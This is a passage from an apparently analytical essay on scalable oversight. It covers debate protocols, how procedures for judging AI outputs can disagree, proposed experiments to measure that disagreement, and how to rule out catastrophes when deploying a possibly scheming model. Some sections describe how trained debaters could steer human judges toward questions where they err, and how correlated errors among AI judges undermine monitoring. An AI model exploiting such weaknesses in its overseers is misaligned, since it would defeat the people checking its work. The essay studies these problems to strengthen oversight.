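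They measure this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must weigh at least 1 in total. The smallest combined weight of all the subclaims that satisfies this rule is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or nearly 4. With 50, every supporting paper needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the conclusion needs all n subclaims, ρ is n.

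Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over k levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵏ. With three levels, 99 subclaims per claim and ρ = 4, this bound is one in 64. About 290 runs, with one human judgment each, would catch a false claim 99% of the time, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves. If every subclaim were necessary, Bob's guaranteed chance in one run would be one in 970,299. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use the judge only by asking her questions.

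Sensitivity matters in much the same way when judgments are contested as when they are false. If procedures have an independent 1% chance of disagreeing about each paper, the chance that at least 17 of the 66 are contested is less than one in a billion billion, while the chance that at least one of the 50 is contested is about 40%. A majority is much less reassuring if 20 of the 66 papers use the same dataset, because one contested judgment about that dataset could remove all 20.

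Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, rely on a similar property for protocols with one AI system and no opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. A judge can then check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε instead of all of them. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that developers could make a task robust by rephrasing its questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These measures should help with noise and unlucky wording, but they would do little if two procedures each give a stable answer and those answers differ.

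### Who chooses the judge's questions?

Any estimate of d comes from a sample of questions, which may not resemble the ones that debaters send to the judge. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the distribution that trained debaters induce at the leaves, and calls the two "super different".

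Suppose two procedures disagree on 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions about how to read research papers. A debater who is sure to lose on the other 9,900 has a strong incentive to steer towards those 100. If training makes debaters good enough at this that half of their debates end on one of the 100, the procedures disagree in 50% of debates rather than 1%, though neither procedure has changed. Debaters can also write new questions that aren't among the 10,000.

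A low rate of disagreement in ordinary use, d, would give some protection if debaters couldn't change the mix of questions very much. If no question is more than K times as common in debates as in ordinary use, the rate of disagreement in debates is at most K × d. If d is 1%, that limit is 5% when K is 5, but 100% when K is 100, which rules nothing out. Nothing in the training keeps K small, and K has no limit for a question that never comes up in ordinary use.

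The company can at least record the questions its trained debaters ask. Irving points out that developers may know less about the natural distribution of questions than about the one the debaters induce. But for both distributions, he treats the claim that people are rarely wrong as an assumption.

### Letting the opponent rewrite some answers

Irving's post also proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic errors without requiring anyone to know where they are. He starts with a protocol that would be safe if the human judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but that is unsafe in practice because real judges make too many. Alice argues for a claim, Bob argues against it, and the protocol adds some rules:

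1. Treat the human as a stochastic oracle, H: X → ΔY. For every question in the set X, H returns a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y. The judge might say "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and a protocol can see through this noise by asking repeatedly.
2. Assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ.
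3. Let Bob choose a rule R that marks some questions for rejection. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
4. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, let Bob replace her answer with any answer he likes.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

To see why this gives protection, suppose Alice's claim is false and her argument works only because the judge is wrong about certain questions. We assume the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob could mark exactly those and correct them, and Alice would lose. If she wins no matter which questions Bob marks, her argument would also have worked with all the mistakes corrected. Nobody has to determine whether Bob's changes were corrections or lies.

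The rule R has to cover every possible question, so it is far too large for Bob to write down. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Cliff decides whether to reject each question that comes up, and is reset every time so that his answers can't depend on earlier ones. He also judges a sample of questions from μ, as a check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff has to have thought through a lot before the debate begins, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard. Irving is also less sure what happens if the debaters' computing power is limited.

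### How would anyone know ε?

Wei Dai asks in the comments how a developer could decide what ε should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replies with two suggestions. Sometimes the developer can pay for more accurate answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare them with the judge's. He says this gives "some purchase on ε" if the developer knows μ, but that knowing μ is hard. Otherwise, the developer can increase ε until the system stops making progress on the tasks it is needed for, and then reduce it a little, though he concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

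The first suggestion seems useful but incomplete, because a comparison with better-resourced judges can't reveal errors that both groups make. From the second, the company would learn how much error it has the resources to guard against, which may be much less than its judges make.

Wei Dai's other objection is that Alice might hardly ever win. He replaces the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives every program the same probability. Only a tiny fraction of programs have anything to do with T, so Bob can mark all the relevant ones and rewrite the oracle's answers about them. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer herself, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

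The 99 papers have the same problem. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark 100 of them, and he needs only 17 to overturn a majority of 66. An argument that is comfortably robust by Li and colleagues' measure can therefore fail here. Chen and colleagues avoid this because their ε is a share of the questions asked during the computation, whereas Irving's is a share of a possibly much larger pool.

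Irving's reply explains how to set ε but doesn't address this analogy. As Wei Dai notes, the objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question under debate. If Bob had to choose it beforehand, he couldn't aim it at Alice's argument, but he would have to anticipate the judge's mistakes on every subject. The company could instead define μ as the questions that come up in debates about this claim. Bob's allowance would then be small compared with the argument, but the company would need to know how often its judges are wrong on those questions, which are the hardest to check. The objection threatens the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, because it concerns true claims that Alice can't establish.

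Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thinks a single error rate is too simple a model of people, who make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under someone's influence. Manipulation can also produce errors in a predictable direction. A skilled debater could create some of these conditions, which makes it even riskier to rely on an ordinary error rate.

### From error to divergence

Irving's protocol is about mistakes, and his post doesn't discuss admissible procedures that disagree. He doesn't propose applying the protocol to such procedures, and nobody seems to have tested that extension of his argument.

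Suppose that long study and a panel produce leaf verdicts that differ on at most a fraction δ of the questions drawn from μ. The company runs the debate with the long-study verdicts and lets Bob rewrite up to a fraction δ of them. Bob could replace every verdict on which the panel differs with the panel's verdict, so if Alice wins whatever he does, she would also have won with the panel's verdicts. The result therefore doesn't depend on which of the two procedures the company chose. The same is true of any other procedure that differs from long study on at most a fraction δ of the questions.

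This version partly answers Wei Dai's first objection, because measuring δ doesn't require knowing the true answers. The company can run both procedures on a sample of questions and count how often they differ. Irving's suggested comparison of the judge with a better-resourced team already measures something like δ.

But the guarantee is weaker, since it covers only agreement, not truth. If the results of long study and the panel's judgments rest on the same false assumption, they will differ on few questions, Bob will have a small allowance, and Alice may win with a false claim. A loss for Alice is also hard to interpret, because the claim could be false, the verdict could depend on the procedure, or she could just have lacked a robust enough argument. The company could hold a second debate with Alice arguing for the opposite claim, and might have to abstain if she lost that too.

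Wei Dai's second objection still applies, but the company might remedy this by letting Bob substitute only answers that some admissible procedure actually gives. He could no longer insist that a correct sum is wrong, because no admissible procedure would give that answer. To enforce this rule, the company would have to run another procedure, but only on the questions Bob marks that come up in the debate. That would be easy if the procedure is an afternoon with an assistant, but very expensive if it is three months of study.

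This version does not help with choosing the distribution of questions. A δ measured on ordinary questions gives no more protection against the questions that debaters seek out than an ordinary error rate does.

Even if the procedures agree on nearly all of the debaters' questions, one contested judgment near the top of an argument can decide the outcome. UK AISI expects most real arguments to include at least one such unstable point. For example, people usually spell out what a question means before they present evidence, and if they get that wrong, all the evidence is about the wrong question. Computer scientists have proved that redundancy can make a computation reliable even when its parts are unreliable, and UK AISI asks whether similar theorems exist for arguments in ordinary language.

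The ten papers are unstable in this way because the decision depends on how sure a panel is of the assumption the papers share. Prover-estimator debate would probably reject any argument for deployment that relies on the papers. To get the missing redundancy, the company would need a separate argument for deployment that doesn't use the assumption.

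## How could the boundary be measured?

The evidence so far tests the confined and pervasive views only indirectly. Experimenters have compared debate, panels and other procedures on questions with known answers, while studies of open questions have mostly compared people or AI agents who followed the same procedure. A direct test would run several admissible procedures on the same questions. It would also vary how hard the answers are to verify separately from how much they depend on contested values. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, though researchers have tried parts of it with AI judges, so the design below is a proposal.

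### Four kinds of question

Value judgments usually rest on facts, and those facts can be easy or hard to check. This gives four kinds of question:

| | Little depends on contested values | Much depends on contested values |
|---|---|---|
| Facts easy to verify | Can this function overflow? | Was the prognosis in this short transcript too blunt? |
| Facts hard to verify | Is the chance that this model is scheming below 1%? | Is the chance that this model is scheming low enough to deploy it? |

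If the factual questions were all about programming and the value questions all about medicine, any difference between them could be due to the subject. The company can reduce this problem by pairing a question with an altered version of itself. To make the overflow question harder to verify, it could forbid every procedure from running the code. To make the question about scheming depend more on values, it could replace "below 1%" with "low enough to deploy", as in the table, so that the reviewer has to supply her own threshold. If it writes pairs this way, the company also doesn't have to sort existing questions into factual and evaluative ones, a task on which Borgohain and Mariathas's AI models often disagreed.

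Every question would then go through each procedure (solitary study, an AI assistant, a debate and a panel) at least twice, because a single run can't show how noisy a procedure is. An AI reviewer can start a new conversation for the second run, but a person would remember her first verdict, so human runs need a different reviewer from the same pool.

With 50 questions in each cell, four procedures and two runs, the company needs 1,600 verdicts. At one working day per verdict, that is about seven years of one person's work, and the panels' extra members would add to it. If each solitary study lasted three months, that procedure alone would take a hundred years of work. The company would probably have to use AI reviewers for most of the experiment and people, with a few days each, for a smaller part.

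### Subtracting the noise

Suppose that one run of a debate says "yes" to a question with probability p, and one run of a panel says "yes" with probability q. They disagree when one says "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the debate disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the panel with probability 2q(1 − q). The excess disagreement is the disagreement between the procedures minus the average disagreement within them:

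p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

If the debate returns "yes" 90% of the time and the panel 40%, they disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Two runs of the debate disagree with probability 0.18 and two runs of the panel with probability 0.48, an average of 0.33. The excess over that average is 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25, the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.4. If both returned "yes" 60% of the time, they would disagree on 48% of runs, but so would two runs of the same procedure, and the excess would be zero.

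This is half of what statisticians call the energy distance. According to *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical data, the energy distance is twice the average distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other, minus the average distance between two draws from the first, minus the average distance between two draws from the second. *Variable Importance Assessments and Backward Variable Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (2018) notes that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

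The general form is useful because some verdicts aren't "yes" or "no". If reviewers may also answer "either is defensible", the company can set the distance between any two different answers to one. If they give probabilities, it can use the difference between them, preferably after converting each to the logarithm of the odds, so that the trusting panel's 0.27% and the doubtful panel's 4.8% don't count as nearly the same. For more than two procedures, *DISCO analysis* (2010) gives a way to split the total spread into a part between groups and a part within them.

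If the company has only a few runs, squaring the difference between its estimates of p and q will overstate the excess on average. With two runs each, two procedures that both toss a fair coin would show an average excess of 0.25, though the true excess is zero. Comparing separate runs in pairs and subtracting, as in the definition, removes this bias. The estimate for a single question can then be negative, but averaging over many questions corrects for that. With 50 questions and two runs of each coin-tossing procedure, the average would have a standard error of about 0.06.

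### What happens when one judge gets different instructions?

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, made nearly the same calculation for a single AI judge. GPT-4.1 compared two models' fixed answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts under eight sets of instructions, with at least two runs of each. The outcome for each prompt was a win for either model or a tie.

When Yorke reran the same judge with the default instructions, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. With instructions that asked for a verdict without any reasoning, it changed on 5.6%. Outcomes differed between the two sets of instructions on 41.6% of prompts, and subtracting the average rerun rate of 13.4% leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, but most of that was noise, and the excess was 6.7 points.

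A developer who looked only at the models' overall scores would have missed even this smaller effect. The accuracy-first instructions moved the overall score by about half a point, because changes in one direction nearly cancelled changes in the other. Training labels don't cancel in this way, since the model learns from each label on a particular answer.

Yorke's data also show why the excess needs some interpretation. When the judge gave no reasoning, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties, and only 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. Most of the disagreement therefore came from new ties rather than reversed verdicts.

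A procedure can also produce an excess by being more consistent. If a debate approves an assessment 60% of the time and a panel approves it 95% of the time, the excess is 0.12, but a company that runs each procedure many times and takes the most common verdict will approve the assessment with either one. If the approval rates are 55% and 45%, the excess is only 0.01, but the most common verdicts differ. The company should therefore also report how often the most common verdicts differ and how close the votes were.

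Close calls also affect the comparison between cells. When Yorke reran the default judge, outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts where an earlier run had found no preference, but on only about 5% of those where it had found a strong one. Changing the instructions also had more effect on close calls. If the company's hard-to-verify questions happened to include more close calls, they would look more contested for that reason alone.

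The excess can't detect disagreement between reviewers that stays the same across procedures. Suppose half the reviewers in the pool always favour a blunt prognosis and half always oppose one, whether they study alone or judge a debate. Then p and q are both 50%, and the excess is zero because the choice of procedure makes no difference. The verdict still depends entirely on which reviewer is chosen. When different people supply the repeated runs, the company should also report the disagreement within each procedure rather than dismiss all of it as noise.

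Noise is often the smaller part of the disagreement among AI judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judges ten times and found that the scores of three different models varied two to four times as much as one model's repeated scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with one another 76% of the time. It treats random variation, consistent bias, the instructions and the identity of the judge as four separate sources of uncertainty. Running one judge many times would deal only with random variation.

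### What would each view predict?

The figures in this table are invented, but they show the pattern that would support each view.

| Kind of question | Average excess on the confined view | Average excess on the pervasive view |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, easy to verify | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value-laden, easy to verify | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Factual, hard to verify | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Value-laden, hard to verify | 0.21 | 0.24 |

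The most important row is for factual questions that are hard to verify. An excess there close to the figure for easy factual questions would support the confined view, while one close to the figures for value-laden questions would support the pervasive view. With a standard error of 0.06, the experiment could usually distinguish 0.02 from 0.16, but it would need more questions to distinguish 0.02 from 0.08. The company should decide which differences would support which view before it collects any verdicts. Otherwise, each side will be able to claim that an intermediate result supports it.

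Very different situations can also produce the same average. An excess of 0.16 could mean that the procedures differ by 40 points on every question, or that they give completely opposite answers to 16% of the questions and agree on the rest. The second case would be easier to manage if the company could identify the 16%.

To test the confined view's other prediction, about sharing facts, the company could combine the facts each procedure relied on into one list, give it to new reviewers, and run all the procedures again. The list should leave out the verdicts so that reviewers can't copy them, since Gao and Xiao's agents became more alike by copying highly rated reports.

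Existing studies offer rough figures for value-laden questions, though none was designed for this comparison. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one part of the study, they changed only the layout of the task, such as whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation. Verdicts from structured layouts agreed 67.6% of the time. When the models repeated the task with no changes, their verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases.

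Subtracting the second figure from the disagreement between layouts leaves roughly 19 to 28 points. That is probably too high, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured self-disagreement on their whole collection but tested the layouts on a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, which may have contained more difficult cases. Yorke's seven comparisons with the default instructions gave excesses from 3.8 to 35.0 points on mathematics and coding, so the excess for moral dilemmas is not unusually large. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges, instructions and sets of possible verdicts. Both studies also varied prompts rather than real idealization procedures.

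### Bringing in the truth later

The excess shows how much procedures disagree, not which one is right. Suppose the company later learns the answers to 200 factual questions that were hard to verify at the time:

| | Debate right | Debate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 120 | 20 |
| Panel wrong | 20 | 40 |

Before the answers arrived, the company knew only that the procedures agreed on 160 questions and differed on 40. It now knows that both were wrong on a quarter of the questions where they agreed, and that neither was better on the 40 where they differed, so switching procedures would not have improved accuracy.

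The company could get such answers by including forecasts that will resolve within months. Each procedure would give its verdict before the event, so nobody could look up the result. The company could save time by using events that have already happened and AI judges trained before them, but it isn't always clear when a model's training data end. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and left out every market that resolved during a six-month period around the models' estimated cutoffs. It compared each model with a rule that always predicts the overall frequency of "yes", which is a fairer baseline than a coin toss because outcomes on Polymarket aren't evenly split.

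Forecasts could also help with disagreements about probability, such as 5% against 30%. Out of 200 fairly independent events, a 5% estimate implies about 10 occurrences and a 30% estimate about 60. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also measuring how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events, since that requires the same skill as combining ten papers that share an assumption.

In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues also propose two other sources of answers. One is research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers must have made judgments that were hard to supervise at the time but whose results are now known. Bowkis and colleagues would give agents the project's notes, logs and code and measure how well they continue it. The company could adapt this by cutting off the record halfway and using each procedure to judge whether the project's main claim would hold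 up.

The results have to be new to the judges. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biomedical studies, uses only papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among those agents' models. It excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier preprints had appeared. *BioStudyBench* cites evidence that models told to ignore what they know still use later knowledge when it is relevant. People have no training cutoff, so the company would also have to ask its human reviewers whether they had heard about the result.

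Which judge scores best can depend on the date of the test material. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, compared scores on material from before and after models' cutoffs. In its awards task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.7 percentage points lower on the later material, while several other models scored at least ten points higher. The later items may have been easier or harder, so these changes don't prove that the models had memorized earlier answers.

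Bowkis and colleagues also propose using questions that experts can settle but the judges can't. For instance, a cryptographer might quickly see that an encryption scheme leaks information, while a programmer without that training could study it for a week and miss the flaw. The programmer would judge the scheme using each procedure, and the company would compare the results with the cryptographer's verdict. This takes days rather than years, and the company can choose questions that depend on correlated evidence.

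However, expert verdicts are an imperfect substitute for the truth. If the experts share a mistake, a procedure that avoids it will look worse than one that repeats it. Accuracy on these questions may also not carry over to questions about scheming.

Waiting longer would allow harder questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes 200 astronomy questions that its researchers fixed in August 2026, to be scored against research published from 2027 to 2030. Nobody can finish scoring them until 2031, when the company will probably be using very different models. None of these methods would help with the purely evaluative part of the value-laden questions.

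### Agreement from a shared bias

If every procedure makes the same mistake, the excess will be zero. This is the most serious confound in testing the confined view, particularly if the same AI model serves as assistant, debater and panel member.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" neither implies nor contradicts "A man is on a stage". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

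Kohli then measured how far the judges made their mistakes on the same pairs. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation brings this number closer to 1 / 0.391, so any number of them would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between four and six, depending on the set of questions.

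All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of those labels would have been wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the 71.8% of its best member, and on two other sets of sentence pairs the best member beat the panel. Even with the most confusing items removed, leaving only pairs where at least 80% of people had agreed on the label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

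*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent votes. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In the study of astronomy questions, the researchers measured agreement between their raters on 90 items using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The leading AI models scored 0.60 with one another, while two human annotators scored 0.17. A developer who checked AI judges only against other AI judges would have thought the ratings much more reliable than they were.

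Comparing judgments with real outcomes can expose this kind of agreement. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and measures which does better. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the outcomes. Without the outcomes, their agreement would have looked like good evidence that their predictions were right.

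Shared errors don't always show that judges share a bias, though, because independent judges also make more of their mistakes on hard questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that all 32 judges differed from the human label on 38 items in one dataset, where fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. It gives varying difficulty as a possible cause. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty by grouping pairs by how much people disagreed about them. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Finer groups explained more, but most of the gap remained.

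The human labels can also be wrong. In a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had AI judges assess 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Three inexpensive judges from different companies all picked a winner in 2,351 of these comparisons. All three disagreed with the user's vote in 15.8% of those, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with users had been independent.

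Han and Kim caution against reading that as a shared bias, because each comparison had only one user's vote. If the user chose an answer that most readers would consider worse, every competent judge would disagree with the vote.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a quarter of users vote for the worse answer, and each of three judges independently picks the worse answer 15% of the time. Each judge then disagrees with the vote with probability 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 32.5%. If these disagreements were independent, all three judges would disagree with the vote 3.4% of the time. But they do so with probability 0.25 × 0.85³ + 0.75 × 0.15³, or 15.6%. Both numbers are very close to Han and Kim's, even though the hypothetical judges share no bias.

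Nobody knows whether users are that unreliable, so the calculation doesn't rule out shared bias. Han and Kim's other results suggest that noise in the votes accounts for a good part of the effect. When they combined many votes to decide which of two chatbots people preferred, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. The judges were also less likely to all disagree with the vote when people had a clearer preference between the chatbots.

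The company therefore needs reference answers that are more reliable than one person's vote, at least for part of its sample. It could then compare how often the procedures are wrong together with what each procedure's own error rate on questions of similar difficulty would predict. A small excess over that prediction would support the confined view much more strongly if the shared error rate were also small. Some procedures should rely on people with little or no AI help, since human panels seem to be more independent.

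### Choosing the procedures

The result depends on which procedures count as admissible. Four versions of the same debate would show hardly any excess, while one badly designed procedure could produce a large excess by itself. In Han and Kim's study, five judges each ranked nine chatbots, and their rankings' correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest correlation, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or that setting was responsible. A defender of the confined view would say that such a judge was never admissible, and a defender of the pervasive view might reply that nobody had objected to it before seeing the results.

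To prevent this argument, the company should ask people on both sides to approve the list of procedures in advance. Yorke similarly recommends choosing a small set of plausible judge setups beforehand and reporting the results of rerunning each one unchanged. Any later decision to exclude a procedure should depend on how it was run, not on its verdicts. Researchers may still depart from a careful plan. Han and Kim, for example, registered six judges but dropped one after seeing some of the results. They disclosed the change and described the reason as logistical.

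The company should also report the excess for every pair of procedures. If debate, solitary study and assistance agree with one another but all differ from the panel, the average alone would suggest general disagreement and hide the need to investigate why the panel differs.

Four procedures are still a small sample of the admissible ones. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models that score texts. It treats its seven models as random draws from a larger population of models, then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the texts and how much from the choice of model. Differences between texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation on average across the qualities scored, but 74% for sentiment. The company could analyse its procedures in this way, but nobody has a list of all admissible procedures to draw from at random, and an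 estimate from four of them would be very uncertain.

### Vague questions

Vague wording could produce an excess even on factual questions, as in the problem about painting a cube. The company could ask several people to restate each question, and rewrite any that they restate differently. It should do this before anyone answers the questions, because if it rewrote only those that caused disagreement, and kept rewriting until the disagreement went away, it would be sure to confirm the confined view.

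The wording can also affect verdicts when the question seems clear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote their dilemmas without changing the moral conflict. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered the verdict 7.5% of the time, which was within the models' noise. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered it 24.3% of the time. Testing every procedure on the same few wordings and averaging the results would keep the effect of an unlucky phrase from being mistaken for an effect of the procedure.

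For the disagreements that remain, the company could borrow a method from *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which treats ambiguity and disagreement as separate problems. People who disagree about a case discuss it and write a guideline for similar cases, instead of a verdict on that one. The company could add the guideline to the question and rerun the procedures with new reviewers. If a guideline such as "count rotated paintings as the same" removes the excess, the question was probably vague. If the guideline is "prefer candour to kindness", the procedures may then agree, but only because the guideline already settles the value judgment.

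The sample should also include questions that trained debaters put to their judges, because procedures may disagree on those far more often than on ordinary questions.

### From feasible procedures to ideal ones

Scalable oversight aims at the judgment people would reach under much better conditions than any experiment can provide. A large excess after one day of work might mean that one day wasn't enough. The company could test this by running each procedure at several strengths, for example with an hour, a day and a week of work, and with correspondingly longer debates.

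If the excess on hard factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.08 and then to 0.03, that would suggest most of the disagreement came from mistakes that further effort can fix. The confined view would then look plausible for well-resourced procedures, even if the pervasive view described the ones that companies can afford. If the excess fell only from 0.20 to 0.13 and then to 0.12, more work of the same kind would probably not remove it. The cause could be indeterminacy, but could also be unresolved evidence or a flaw in one procedure that extra time doesn't correct.

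The excess can also rise as procedures improve, because random variation in their answers masks differences between them. If a debate returns "yes" 60% of the time and a panel returns "yes" 40% of the time, their most common answers already differ, but the excess is only 0.04. If extra work makes both more consistent, so that they return "yes" 95% and 5% of the time, the excess rises to 0.81.

A falling excess isn't always an improvement either. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, while the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The company should therefore also track accuracy at each strength, on the questions whose answers it eventually learns.

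Even a long plateau could end, as the dispute over continental drift did. The company can't run its procedures for decades to see whether a plateau lasts, but it can run a smaller test on questions that experts can settle. It could give non-experts an hour, a day and a week to study the encryption scheme, predict from the trend where the procedures would end up, and compare that prediction with the cryptographer's answer. If such predictions were usually wrong, the company would have little reason to trust a similar prediction about scheming.

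## Can oversight work where the procedures still disagree?

The company may have to label its data and decide about deployment while its procedures still give different verdicts, without knowing whether more work would resolve the differences. It could act only on verdicts that all the procedures share, or leave disputed cases out of training. It could also train on the full range of verdicts, or gradually improve its reviewer until she can settle more of the disputes herself. Researchers have suggested versions of all four options, and each has drawbacks.

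### Verdicts that every procedure shares

After arguing that there may be no privileged way to idealize a person, Carlsmith considers tolerating the indeterminacy. His possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so spending his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats would be a mistake whichever plausible self he listens to. He compares this to people who can't agree on a voting procedure but would all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. He also thinks any of these selves might create a better world than he would without further reflection, so picking the "wrong" one might still be an improvement.

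The medical chatbot is a good candidate for this approach. The company's procedures disagree about whether to tell a patient straight away that median survival is eight months, but all of them would rule out telling her it is eight years. The company can train firmly against that lie without deciding how to weigh candour against kindness.

But a patient who asks how long she has to live needs a reply, and there may be no reply that all the procedures accept.

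Requiring unanimity also rejects more good answers as the list of procedures grows. If each procedure independently rejects 5% of good answers, 81% of good answers pass four procedures and only 36% pass twenty. One eccentric procedure could block almost every answer. Carlsmith's version is looser, since he allows that a few selves may disagree and gives weight to what most of them conclude. A company that adopted it would have to choose how large a majority to require.

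The agreement about bricks also depends on which selves count as plausible. Brainwashing could turn anyone into a brick-eater, so Carlsmith's selves agree only if he excludes it. Deciding what to exclude is harder when people disagree about whether a debate informed the reviewer or manipulated her.

### Is it enough to rule out catastrophes?

A more modest hope is that overseers need to agree only about catastrophes. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

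In his model, an AI agent earns a reward for doing its task well, and a judge separately decides whether a record of its behaviour is catastrophic. Before the agent acts in the real world, a second AI system tries to invent situations in which the agent would behave catastrophically. Each situation it finds becomes a training example with a penalty, until it finds no more. If this works, people can still disagree about the rewards, and the worst result is an agent that some of them find less useful.

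The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Its example of an engineering assistant assumes that someone can build a detector with a reasonable chance of catching all catastrophes, and that an assistant can be useful without ever triggering the detector.

A wide safety margin makes small disagreements harmless. If some reviewers think that driving down a residential street becomes catastrophic at 50 miles per hour and others say 65, the company can forbid anything above 30, and the car will still get people home.

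But somebody has to be the judge, and Christiano thinks a person could judge weak systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless, so he would have it judged by a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than it is. The team needs a procedure for reaching its verdicts, and another admissible procedure might give different verdicts.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the judge can't go by outcomes alone, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does. He suspects the judge would have to ask whether it was knowable beforehand that the agent's actions would cause something bad. The answer depends on how strong the evidence was at the time, which is what the trusting and doubtful panels disagree about.

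Consider a borderline decision about whether to deploy the new model, which could repair flaws in the software that controls a power grid. Both panels agree that if the company holds the model back, there is a 2% chance that attackers will exploit the flaws and cause a catastrophe. They also agree that an honest model would prevent the attack and that a scheming one would cause an equally bad catastrophe itself. They disagree only about how likely the model is to be scheming.

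| | Risk of catastrophe if the company deploys | Risk if it holds back | Choice the panel considers catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting panel | 0.27% | 2% | Holding back |
| Doubtful panel | 4.8% | 2% | Deploying |

The company has no options left if it rules out everything that either panel considers catastrophic, and it rules out nothing if it excludes only what both consider catastrophic. Christiano's model assumes that the agent can behave in some way that never counts as catastrophic. That assumption can fail when one procedure's objection is enough to make an act count as catastrophic.

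The company might find a compromise, such as having the model work on an isolated copy of the software while engineers check every repair. Both panels could accept this if the repairs would be finished before the attackers strike. So ruling out catastrophes may be enough when there is a cautious option with little downside, as there is for the car. It is much less useful when the cautious option is also dangerous.

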